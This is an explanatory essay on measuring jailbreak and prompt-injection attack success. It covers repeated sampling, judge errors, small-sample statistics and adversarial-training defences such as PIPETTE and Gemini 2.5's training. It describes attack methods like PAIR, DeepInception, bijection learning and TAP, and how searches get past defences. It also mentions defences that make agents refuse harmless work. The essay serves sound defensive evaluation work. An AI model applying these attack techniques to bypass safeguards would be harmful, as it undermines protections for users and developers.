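One attack can look far stronger than another if it gets more replies to each request. The developers of the Generation Exploitation attack, which varies the settings a model uses to choose its words, reported that it succeeded on 89% of requests, compared with 31% for GCG. For each request, they scored the best of 392 replies from their own attack but only a single reply from GCG. Even if each reply has only a 1% chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful reply in 392 is about 98%.

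Chouldechova and colleagues repeated part of this experiment on two Llama 2 models. With one reply per request, the success rate stayed at about 20% across most settings. With 49 replies per request, it rose as the settings made the model's choice of words more random. The extra randomness lowered the chance of success for many requests, but raised it for others from almost zero to a small chance, which is often enough for at least one success in 49 tries.

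A defence that adds randomness, such as paraphrasing, could have the same effect. Suppose 20 of 100 requests always succeed without a defence and the other 80 never do. The success rate is then 20%, whether the attacker tries once or 50 times. Now suppose a random defence gives every request a 5% chance of succeeding on each try. The average over attempts falls to 5%, so the defence helps against an attacker who gets one try. But the share of requests that succeed at least once in 50 tries rises to about 92%, so the defence makes things worse against an attacker who can try that many times.

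CASCADE partly avoided this problem by giving all attacks in a class the same query budget. Another safeguard is to send the plain request, without a jailbreak, as many times as the attack is allowed to try. Chouldechova and colleagues did this with the 160 requests on a Llama 2 model, with settings that made its replies very random. Within 50 tries, 83% of the requests succeeded. The best of 17 jailbreaks in an earlier study had reached 88% with about as many tries. The two studies used different judges, so the five-point gap isn't exact, but most of the jailbreak's apparent success may have come from repetition.

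The number of attempts can also change which attack has the higher success rate. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compared eight attacks on three small open models, using 50 harmful requests. On Vicuna, an attack that repeatedly rewords the request succeeded on 64% of requests, and DeepInception, which hides the request in a fictional story, succeeded on 32%. The rewording attack could generate up to 25 replies per request and DeepInception only one. When the team allowed each attack five replies per request, DeepInception succeeded on 66% and the rewording attack on 16%.

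Part of that reversal may be due to fewer starting points rather than fewer replies, because the team reduced the number of replies by cutting the rewording attack from five separate searches to one. Equal numbers of replies also don't mean equal amounts of computation, because the rewording attack makes extra calls to write and check its prompts.

### Two attacks that break different cases

Suppose a tester runs two attacks on the same 100 cases, and each breaks 30, so the average success rate is 30%. An attacker who tries both succeeds on 30% of the cases if the attacks break the same 30, 50% if they share ten, and 60% if they share none.

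Athalye and colleagues advise testers to run many attacks and use the best one for each case. Written as success rates, the two options are

best single attack = max over attacks of ( average over cases of success )

best attack for each case = average over cases of ( max over attacks of success )

In the example where the attacks break different cases, the best single attack succeeds on 30% of cases, while using the best attack for each case succeeds on 60%. The per-case rate is never lower than the single-attack rate. It describes an attacker who can try every attack, so the tester should include the queries used by all the attacks when stating the budget.

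The choice of figure can change the verdict on a defence. Suppose that a filter stops one of the two attacks completely and has no effect on the other:

| Cases the attacks break | Average, before and after | Combined rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Different cases | 30% → 15% | 60% → 30% |
| The same cases | 30% → 15% | 30% → 30% |

The average falls by half either way. But if both attacks break the same cases, the filter gives no protection against someone who can use either.

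### Success across an attack's settings

Even a single attack usually has settings that someone must choose, such as which template to use or how many rounds to run. Researchers often report only the best combination. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, propose that they publish the success rate for every combination they tested, along with two summary measures:

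variant sensitivity = (best rate − mean rate) ÷ best rate

union coverage = requests broken by at least one combination ÷ all requests

Variant sensitivity is 0 if all combinations do equally well and close to 1 if only one of many works. Union coverage is the combined success rate when each combination is treated as a separate attack.

PAIR was tested with three templates and up to three rounds, giving nine combinations. Bijection learning, which teaches the model a code by example and then sends the harmful request in that code, was tested with 36 combinations. All the tests used 100 requests.

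| Attack and model | Best rate | Mean rate | Variant sensitivity | Union coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR on Mistral-7B | 69% | 39.7% | 0.43 | 88% |
| PAIR on Qwen3-0.6B | 75% | 51.6% | 0.31 | 93% |
| Bijection on Mistral-7B | 81% | 15.9% | 0.80 | 100% |
| Bijection on Llama-3.1-8B | 17% | 2.7% | 0.84 | 43% |

A developer who saw only the 17% success rate for bijection learning on Llama-3.1-8B would underestimate the attack, because its 36 combinations together broke 43 of the 100 requests.

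Both measures depend on which combinations the researchers include. Most of the bijection settings on Mistral-7B did badly, but the six that left all the letters unchanged succeeded on 49% to 81% of requests. For those six alone, variant sensitivity would be 0.19 instead of 0.80. Adding settings that don't work can raise variant sensitivity, so the figure is only useful alongside the full list of settings.

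If every letter stays the same in those six settings, the request reaches the model in plain English, so the code can't be what makes the attack work. Perhaps the examples sent beforehand make the model more compliant, or Mistral-7B often answers such requests anyway. A success rate for plain requests would help to tell these explanations apart, but Maple and colleagues don't report one.

Union coverage can also increase just because there are more runs. The best PAIR template broke 69 requests on Mistral-7B in three rounds, and all three templates together broke 88. The best template might have broken some of the 19 extra requests if the team had run it two more times. A fair comparison would give the best template as many runs as the three templates had together.

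Some researchers object that the best single rate is enough, because it shows what an attacker can achieve. Maple and colleagues reply that an attacker can also use several combinations. The right figure depends on the threat model. The best single rate suits a universal attack, whose wording is fixed in advance. If the attacker can keep trying against one chatbot, union coverage is the right figure.

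### When the judge is wrong

Nguyen and colleagues scored their eight attacks in three ways. Keyword matching counts any reply without a listed refusal phrase as a success. A classifier trained on people's preferences between pairs of replies gives a risk score. The third judge is a language model, Qwen3-30B, which decides whether the reply is a refusal (r = 1) or not (r = 0), and rates how specific (s) and convincing (c) it is from 1 to 5. The published method combines these into

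score = (1 − r) × (s + c − 2) ÷ 8

A score above 0.5 counts as a success, so a reply rated 4 for specificity and 3 for being convincing passes, and one rated 3 for both fails.

The table gives success rates for five of the eight attacks and for plain requests. Each rate covers 50 requests on each of three models, or 150 cases.

| Attack | Keyword matching | Classifier | Model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
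| Translation into low-resource languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| PAIR | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
| Repeated rewording | 88.0% | 15.3% | 22.7% |
| DeepInception | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasive rewriting | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Plain requests | 12.7% | 1.3% | 8.0% |

Translation into languages with little training data, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, ranked first of the eight attacks under keyword matching and the classifier, but last under the model judge. The team read 50 of Vicuna's replies, and 31 only translated the request back into English. Keyword matching counts such replies as successes because they contain no refusal phrase, even though they give the attacker nothing useful.

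The model judge may also be wrong, since nobody has checked its accuracy in this study against human labels. The three scoring methods also selected from several replies in different ways, so they may have scored different replies. Compared with the model judge, the classifier produced a much higher success rate for translation and a much lower one for DeepInception, so it isn't consistently stricter or more lenient.

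The choice of judge affects the success rate even more when a request counts as a success if any one of many replies succeeds. Nguyen and colleagues sent each of the 50 plain requests to Llama 2 100 times, using their software's default level of randomness. With one reply per request, the success rate had been 0% under all three judging methods. With 100 replies, it was 100% under keyword matching, 80% under the classifier and 50% under the model judge. One of the researchers read the replies informally and put the rate at about 42%.

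The model probably did give harmful answers to some requests it had refused at first, but much of the 100% success rate came from replies that only avoided the refusal phrases. Some of these replies were incoherent text containing a few words from the request.

More tries give a judge more chances to make a mistake. If it wrongly passes 1% of harmless replies, and its mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one false success in 50 tries is

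1 − 0.99^50 ≈ 39.5%

A tester could therefore report a success rate of nearly 40% for an attack that never works. This judge would seem excellent if the tester checked it only on single replies, so the tester should also check its verdicts on replies it has chosen from many.

### How attacks and defences change the judge's errors

A search can make these errors much more common. If the attack uses the judge's score to decide which prompts to keep, it tends to keep prompts whose replies the judge overrates, even if those replies are harmless.

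Testers can reduce the problem by using one judge to guide the search and another to score the results. Two similar models may make the same mistakes, however, so it also helps if a person reads at least a sample of the successes, as Nasr and colleagues did with all of theirs.

Nguyen and colleagues used Qwen3-30B to guide PAIR's search, to write the prompts for the persuasive rewriting attack and to judge the final results. Persuasive rewriting had the highest success rate under that judge, at 52.7%. Using the same model for the attack and the judging may have raised that rate, but PAIR also used the judge's model and did poorly, so the effect isn't clear.

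A defence can also change the errors a judge makes. If a filter replaces a blocked answer with "This content is unavailable", and that phrase isn't on the list of refusals, keyword matching counts the blocked answer as a successful attack. If a defence paraphrases the prompt, the model may write a vague answer to a slightly different question, and a careless judge might count that useless answer as a successful attack.

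The size of the error depends on how often the judge correctly passes a real success (its true positive rate, TPR) and how often it wrongly passes a failure (its false positive rate, FPR). On average, the tester will measure

measured rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems with the same true success rate of 50%, which one judge measures as 60% for the first and 46% for the second. The judge is right 80% of the time on both. These figures imply that its true positive rate is 90% and its false positive rate is 30% on the first system, compared with 76% and 16% on the second.

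If the two systems were a chatbot without a defence and the same chatbot with one, the tester would report a drop of 14 points, or a relative reduction of 23%, for a defence that did nothing. Knowing the judge's overall accuracy wouldn't reveal the mistake. A tester who has measured both error rates, by comparing the judge with careful human labels for each condition, can correct for them:

α = (measured rate − FPR) ÷ (TPR − FPR)

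For the figure of 46%, this gives (0.46 − 0.16) ÷ (0.76 − 0.16) = 50%.

False positives matter most when a defence works well, because nearly all attacks then fail and the judge might wrongly count some of those failures as successes. If the true success rate is 1%, and the judge has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%, the tester will measure a success rate of about 5.9%. With a false positive rate of 1%, the tester would measure about 1.9%. To compare two very strong defences, a tester therefore needs a judge that almost never counts a failed attack as a success, or a person to check each apparent success.

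Real judges have different error rates on different models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite an earlier study in which a rule-based judge put an attack's success rate at 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A judge based on ChatGPT gave 64% and 36%, which reversed the order of the two models.

### Chance in a test with 40 cases

Even with a perfect judge, chance can greatly affect the success rates in a small test. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports worst-case success rates of 47.5% and 27.5% for attacks on two versions of a small model that were trained differently. Those rates represent 19 and 11 cases out of 40, as Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* points out.

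A 95% confidence interval shows which true rates are reasonably compatible with a result. For small samples, the Wilson interval is a good choice. If p is the measured rate, n is the number of cases and z = 1.96, then

centre = (p + z²/2n) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

half-width = z × √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

The interval runs from about 33% to 62% for 19 successes out of 40, and from about 16% to 43% for 11 out of 40. Even a result of 0 out of 40 would be consistent with a true rate of almost 9%.

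The two intervals overlap, but the true rates may still differ. A standard test that treats the two groups of 40 as unrelated gives a p-value of about 0.065, meaning that a gap at least this large would appear about 6.5% of the time if the versions were equally vulnerable. This is some evidence of a real difference, but not strong evidence. A tester would need about 90 cases for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true rates of 47.5% and 27.5%.

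### Why paired cases need a paired test

Both versions faced the same 40 cases, so their results are paired. Only the cases that break one version but not the other give information about which is more vulnerable. If the versions are equally vulnerable, each of those cases is equally likely to break either one.

McNemar's test uses this idea. Let b be the number of cases that break only version A, and c the number that break only version B. The exact p-value, capped at 1, is

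p = 2 × P( at most min(b, c) heads in b + c tosses of a fair coin )

The totals of 19 and 11 fix the difference between b and c at 8, but not their sizes. The table shows three possibilities:

| Break only A | Break only B | Break both | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 11 | 0.008 |
| 12 | 4 | 7 | 0.08 |
| 19 | 11 | 0 | 0.20 |

The evidence for a difference is strong if every request that broke version B also broke version A, and weak if the two versions failed on completely different requests. The two percentages can't show which happened, so Nguyen and colleagues recommend keeping the result for each request.

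The same test can compare an attack's success rates with and without a defence. It works even if the tester rebuilds the attack for each condition, as long as both conditions use the same cases.

Each of the two PIPETTE rates is the highest of three, because He and colleagues ran three attacks on each version and reported the most successful one. That attack may differ between the versions, and the other two may have broken cases that it missed. So 19 of 40 doesn't mean that the other 21 cases withstood all three attacks.

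Confidence intervals don't account for every source of uncertainty, either. The Wilson interval treats the cases as a random sample, but the researchers chose these 40 because simple attacks had already succeeded on them against an undefended model. The interval also leaves out chance variation in the attack's search and in training. To measure that variation, a tester has to repeat the whole procedure several times, not just generate 100 replies within one run.

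A large number of attempts can make a success rate look more precise than it is. Anthropic's coding test included 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios, or 8,000 in total, but attempts at the same scenario tend to succeed or fail together. The effective sample size for predicting results in a new scenario is therefore much closer to 40 than to 8,000.

### Lost tasks and false alarms

A defence can also lower the attack success rate just by making an agent refuse more, so benign utility should be reported alongside that rate. He et al. measured benign utility for Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B on 97 ordinary AgentDojo tasks. The table gives the number of tasks completed.

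| Defence | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 39 |
| PromptGuard | 62 | 31 |
| MELON | 53 | 32 |
| Training on recorded safe actions | 48 | 15 |

Qwen completed two more tasks with PromptGuard than without a defence, presumably by chance. With MELON, both models completed seven fewer tasks than without a defence, probably because MELON blocked some legitimate tool calls.

Training reduced task completion the most. The team collected attacks with an automated tool and trained each model to act as it would have without the attack. Llama then completed only 15 of the 97 tasks. He and colleagues think that such training can teach an agent to refuse or give up whenever it reads something that sounds like an order, even in harmless data. Some of the agent's apparent resistance to attacks may therefore be a loss of ability.

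Tests on ordinary tasks can understate how much a filter disrupts an agent's work, because the filter may interfere only when there is something to detect. He and colleagues also tested the Qwen agent on 420 cases with an attack called ChatInject, which imitates the formatting of a chat. Without a defence, the attack succeeded in 194 cases and the agent completed the user's task in 134. With PromptGuard, the attack succeeded once, but the agent completed only 68 tasks. The filter discards the whole email or document that contains the injection, including the information the user needed.

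With prompt sandwiching, the attack succeeded in 73 cases and the agent completed 199 tasks. PromptGuard failed only once, but the agent completed fewer tasks. That tradeoff is probably worthwhile for an agent that can move money, though sandwiching may be the better choice for one that summarises public web pages.

PromptGuard's result also means that an attacker who only wants to stop the agent from working can plant text that the filter is sure to recognise. A test that counts only completed injections would record this as a successful defence.

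Utility under attack can also be misleading, because He and colleagues count a user's task as completed even if the attack succeeded too. They trained the larger Qwen3.6-27B with their own method, PIPETTE, and compared it with a version trained with an earlier method, SecOPD. Under an adaptive search, attacks succeeded against the SecOPD agent in 30% of cases and against the PIPETTE agent in 5%, yet the SecOPD agent had slightly higher utility, completing 92.5% of users' tasks compared with 90%.

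AgentDojo's stricter count, which leaves out runs where the attack succeeded, would be more useful here. The paper by He and colleagues doesn't report it for this test, but the two rates it does report show that the figure must be between 62.5% and 70% for SecOPD and between 85% and 90% for PIPETTE. A tester who keeps the result of each case can report the exact figure.

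## Does training on adaptive attacks protect against new ones?

An adaptive search gives a developer a list of prompts that worked. The developer can train the model on them or keep them as a benchmark for later versions. Either way, the prompts are now a fixed attack set, even though an adaptive search found them. A model can overfit to such a set, learning to resist the listed attacks without getting much better at resisting others.

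Suppose an attacker can hijack an agent with ten different tricks, and the developer trains the agent on 5,000 injections from one search, all of which use the same two tricks. Training might stop both tricks completely. Nearly all of another 500 injections from the same search would then fail, even though the agent has never seen their wording. But an attacker who tries any of the other eight tricks may succeed as often as before.

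### Stored attacks and renewed attacks

The easiest approach is to collect attacks once and train on them. StruQ and MetaSecAlign built their training injections from templates, and later searches broke both defences in nearly every case.

A developer can also renew the attacks as the model changes:

1. Search for attacks that work on the current model.
2. Train the model on them, mixed with ordinary tasks so that it doesn't learn to refuse everything.
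3. Search again against the new model, and repeat until the search finds little.

Developers of image classifiers generate new attacks at every training step. Athalye and colleagues attacked nine defences, and the two that kept their claimed accuracy both used this method. It takes much more computation for agents, because testing each candidate injection requires a full run of the agent and its tools.

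The attacker can also improve during training. *AutoPI* (2026), which presents a tool for generating injections, describes two methods for this. One trains an attacker model against increasingly robust targets, and the other, GPT-Red, uses self-play. But if the attacker model keeps using the same few tricks, each round only adds more examples of them.

### Two collections of attacks on the same model

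He and colleagues tested whether a program that finds more attacks also provides better training data. They compared RL-Hammer with PISmith, which Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *PISmith*, had introduced as a way to test defences. Both programs train an attacker model by reinforcement learning. The attacker model writes a group of injections for the same task, and each one earns a reward of 1 if the agent carries out the attacker's goal and 0 if it doesn't. In its basic form, the training then weights each injection by

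advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

If 4 of 16 injections work, each of the 4 gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. Training then makes the attacker model more likely to produce injections like the successful ones. A successful injection gets the same +1.73 whether its trick is old or new, so training does not favour new tricks.

Both programs ran for 250 steps on 560 practice cases from AgentDyn, an extension of AgentDojo with shopping, GitHub and daily-life tasks. On Qwen3-4B, PISmith found 7,132 working injections and broke 69% of the cases at least once. RL-Hammer found 4,282 and broke 33%, although its larger batches gave it about twice as many tries.

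The team then trained a separate copy of the model on each collection and attacked it on 40 AgentDojo cases with ChatInject, TAP and Genetic Search. They used two training methods, reinforcement learning and imitation of recorded safe actions, and repeated everything on Llama-3.1-8B. The table shows how many of the 40 cases succeeded for the most successful of the three attacks. The last column is for PIPETTE's own attack generator.

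| Model and training method | RL-Hammer | PISmith | PIPETTE's generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 | 8 |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, imitation | 6 | 8 | 2 |

The bigger collection produced the weaker defence in three of four tests, as Help Net Security reported, but two of those differences were only one and two cases. The two collections for Llama were almost the same size (1,671 and 1,783), so the Llama tests hardly measure the effect of size. The claim that a larger collection can be worse therefore depends mostly on the gap between 19 and 11 cases, which could be chance in a test of 40.

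Part of that gap may also come from lost ability. The Qwen model trained by reinforcement learning on RL-Hammer's attacks completed 53 of 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for the one trained on PISmith's.

There is better evidence that a large collection of attacks doesn't guarantee a strong defence. PISmith found two-thirds more attacks than RL-Hammer on Qwen, but neither training method gained more than one case from the extra attacks.

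### Measuring whether the attacks repeat a strategy

He and colleagues think the generators reused a few strategies on more and more tasks. They use "strategy" to mean the way an injection overrides the user's request, such as claiming that the user's task is already finished or presenting the attacker's goal as an item in a to-do list.

Both generators can already reward variety in their attacks. PISmith rewards less predictable wording, but reduces this reward once its attacks succeed often enough. RL-Hammer can reward injections that differ in their words or in their embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning). The RL-Hammer paper reports that the attacker model could earn this reward by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text.

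To compare strategies instead of wording, the team used this procedure:

1. A language model reads each successful injection and explains how it redirects the agent, leaving out details such as names and account numbers.
2. A program turns each explanation into an embedding and looks for 32 basic strategies that can be combined to reproduce all the explanations.
3. For a new injection, the program picks the five basic strategies that best match its explanation.
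4. Another language model rates from 1 to 5 how fully those five account for the new injection, and the program rescales the rating to run from 0 to 1.

Step 2 solves a problem called dictionary learning. If X holds the explanations, D the basic strategies and Γ the amount of each strategy in each explanation, the program chooses D and Γ to

minimise ½ × ‖X − DΓ‖² + α × (sum of the absolute values in Γ)

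The first term measures how badly the combinations reproduce the explanations. The second makes each explanation use only a few strategies.

The team used the score to check how well each collection accounted for ChatInject, which none of the generators had seen. If a generator kept finding relevant new strategies, the score should have risen as its collection grew. RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20 on Qwen and 0.35 on Llama, and PISmith's stayed flat or fell after the first 50 steps. PIPETTE's generator reached about 0.60 on Qwen and 0.77 on Llama.

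These scores support the team's explanation but don't prove it. Nobody has checked the language model's ratings against human judgement. The 32 basic strategies mostly reflect common attacks, so the training data could contain a rare strategy that isn't among them. He and colleagues suggest this may be why PISmith's score fell.

The collections differ in other ways too. At each step, PIPETTE's generator worked on twelve practice cases, while the other two generators worked on four. PIPETTE's advantage might come partly from covering more tasks. A direct test would take equal numbers of attacks from the same pool, covering the same tasks, and vary only the number of strategies. He and colleagues don't claim that narrow coverage is the only cause of the differences.

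### How PIPETTE uses this score

PIPETTE's generator gets an extra reward for working attacks that the known strategies don't explain:

coverage reward = success × (1 − score)

A working injection gets a reward of 0.25 if its score is 0.75, and 0.75 if its score is 0.25. A failed injection gets nothing, so the generator can't get a reward by writing nonsense. The program rebuilds its list of strategies every 25 steps and adds the new ones, which reduces the reward for repeating them.

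The defence then trains the agent, before each action, to look for instructions in the data it has just read and to check that every planned tool call serves a goal the user authorised. The agent earns the main reward only if it completes the user's task without carrying out the attack, so it can't earn that reward by refusing everything.

A further reward applies to each token. The program calculates how likely the token would be if someone had told the agent to ignore the injection, and how likely it would be if someone had told the agent to obey it:

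token reward = log( p(token | told to ignore) ÷ p(token | told to obey) )

If the two probabilities are 60% and 20%, the reward is log 3, or about 1.1. This shows which parts of a long run the agent should change, whereas a single reward for the whole run doesn't.

On Qwen3-4B, ChatInject succeeded in 46.2% of cases without training and in 3.6% after training with the main reward alone. Adding the reasoning checks and token reward lowered this to 1.4% and raised the share of user tasks the agent completed under attack from 45.5% to 58.1%.

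### PIPETTE's results against adaptive attacks

The same team had described a very similar defence in June 2026, called RETA, which used the same kind of strategy list and the same two checks. They reported success rates below 10% for each of six adaptive attacks on two small models. PIPETTE is probably a revised version of RETA, although the November paper doesn't mention RETA. The table gives the November results for two adaptive attacks on three models. Each attack column covers 40 cases, and the last column shows benign utility on 97 ordinary tasks.

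| Model | Defence | TAP | Genetic Search | Benign utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 7.5% | 17.5% | 40.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MetaSecAlign | 2.5% | 12.5% | 29.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | PIPETTE | 0.0% | 2.5% | 41.2% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | None | 40.0% | 70.0% | 93.8% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | SecOPD | 15.0% | 30.0% | 84.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | PIPETTE | 2.5% | 5.0% | 92.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | None added | 50.0% | 92.5% | 50.5% |
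| GPT-OSS-20B | PIPETTE | 5.0% | 10.0% | 49.5% |

OpenAI had already trained GPT-OSS-20B, an open model, to give priority to trusted instructions, but Genetic Search still broke 37 of the 40 cases. With PIPETTE, the search broke 4. This is good evidence that PIPETTE's training helps, because the same search was very effective without it. The Llama results are weaker evidence, since Genetic Search broke only 7 cases on Llama with no defence.

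PIPETTE also had almost no effect on the number of ordinary tasks completed. But under attack, the larger Qwen agent completed 87.5% to 90% of users' tasks with PIPETTE, down from 97.5% without it.

He and colleagues used the public prompts for TAP and Genetic Search unchanged, adding no information about PIPETTE. The searches adapted only in response to what the agent did, over up to about 250 tries per case. Knowing how a defence works can help an attacker a lot, as it did when Nasr and colleagues attacked MELON.

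An informed attacker could target PIPETTE's check that a tool call serves the user's goal by looking for situations where the attacker's action is hard to tell apart from a step the user wants. They could also use a stronger attacker model than the team's, which had only 4 billion parameters.

Genetic Search broke MetaSecAlign in only 12.5% of cases here, far below the rate that Nasr and colleagues reached with a similar search on a larger version. It may therefore miss many ways to break PIPETTE too.

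PIPETTE's generator attacks only the original model, so the defence trains on stored attacks. This single round can't reveal weaknesses that the training creates. The team left repeated rounds to future work, partly because a generator that starts again from the original model might succeed too rarely against the trained agent to learn.

### How Google DeepMind trained Gemini 2.5

Shi and colleagues used several search methods to produce attacks for training Gemini 2.5. TAP and Actor Critic generate injections in ordinary language, and Beam Search adds random-looking tokens. Another method generated many thousands more injections from the successful ones. The team placed the injections in varied conversations with different tools and private data.

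To get the safe replies for training, the team followed the untrusted text with a warning not to reveal private information. They kept the replies that ignored the injection and did what the user asked. Training on these replies teaches the model to behave as if the warning were there. PIPETTE's token reward uses a similar idea.

To check for overfitting, the team left some tools out of the training data, which included the email tool but not the calendar tool. They then ran the three searches again on the new model. The table gives the success rate of the best injection from each search.

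| Search | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

Shi and colleagues report an average reduction of about 47%, which matches the average drop in percentage points across the six comparisons. Beam Search accounts for about 60% of the total drop. An attacker can use TAP instead, and TAP's success rate fell by 46 points for email but only 5 for calendar events.

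TAP's results suggest the training worked less well for a tool it hadn't covered. The other two searches don't show this, because Actor Critic's success rate fell by about 38% of its original value in both scenarios and Beam Search failed almost completely in both. The team thinks Gemini 2.5's greater general ability may have made attacks in ordinary language more effective.

The training looked much more effective against the old injections, only 18% of which still worked. They involved five tools that the training had left out, so the model had learned something that carried over to new tools. But the TAP search still got past the model, even though TAP had helped to produce the training data.

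Adding the warning to the trained model lowered the attack's success rate much more than training alone did. In the calendar scenario without the warning, TAP succeeded 100% of the time against Gemini 2.0 and 94.6% of the time against Gemini 2.5, the trained model. With the warning, the rates were 10.8% and 6.2%. Training therefore lowered the rate by about 5 points in both cases, but with the warning in place, that was more than two-fifths of the remaining successes.

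The 6.2% is a good estimate only if the search ran against a model with both the training and the warning. The warning also has a drawback, because users sometimes want an assistant to share private information with people they trust. Shi and colleagues present training as one layer of protection among several and say that it won't make the model immune.

### Keeping whole strategies out of training

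Neither study shows how well training protects against a strategy absent from the training data. Google DeepMind held tools out of training but used the same search methods for training and testing. He and colleagues tested on different tasks and with different attack methods, but their generator could discover the same strategies that those attacks use. They explain PIPETTE's success by saying that it discovered many of these strategies.

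A tester could answer this question by dividing the known attacks by strategy and keeping some strategies out of training completely. PIAtlas, a catalogue of injection techniques presented in *SoK* (2026), could help with the division. It separates ways of writing an injection from ways of searching for one, such as asking for another reply. Many attacks combine several techniques. For example, one technique that practitioners reported can involve both a false claim of authority and text in capitals, which PIAtlas lists separately. The tester would therefore have to remove every attack that uses a held-out strategy, even in part, from the training data, including any warm-up data.

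The test could then run as follows:

1. Pick the held-out strategies at random, before training starts.
2. Train one copy of the model without them. Train another on the same number of attacks from all strategies.
3. Attack both copies and the original model with new injections from the held-out strategies and from the others.
4. Repeat with different strategies held out, since a single choice might happen to be easy or hard.

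Suppose, with invented figures, that the strategies used in training succeed 80% of the time on the original model and 5% on a copy trained against them. The held-out strategies succeed 70% of the time on the original model and 42% on the copy trained without them. Training then prevents 94% of successes for familiar strategies and 40% for unfamiliar ones. If the held-out strategies succeed 6% of the time on a copy trained on all the strategies, they aren't unusually hard to train against, and the gap between 42% and 6% is due to leaving them out.

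The number of held-out strategies matters more than the number of injections. A thousand injections from three held-out strategies provide little evidence about a fourth. The developer also must not use the held-out results to decide when to stop training or which version to release, because the final model would then partly fit them.

This design covers only strategies that someone has already catalogued, so a separate team should attack the finished defence. The team should have a full description of the defence, the trained model and enough tries to learn from failures. The developer shouldn't choose the team's methods, and the team should report every attempt. If the developer later trains on the successful attacks, those attacks join the stored set, and the next version needs a new round of attacks.
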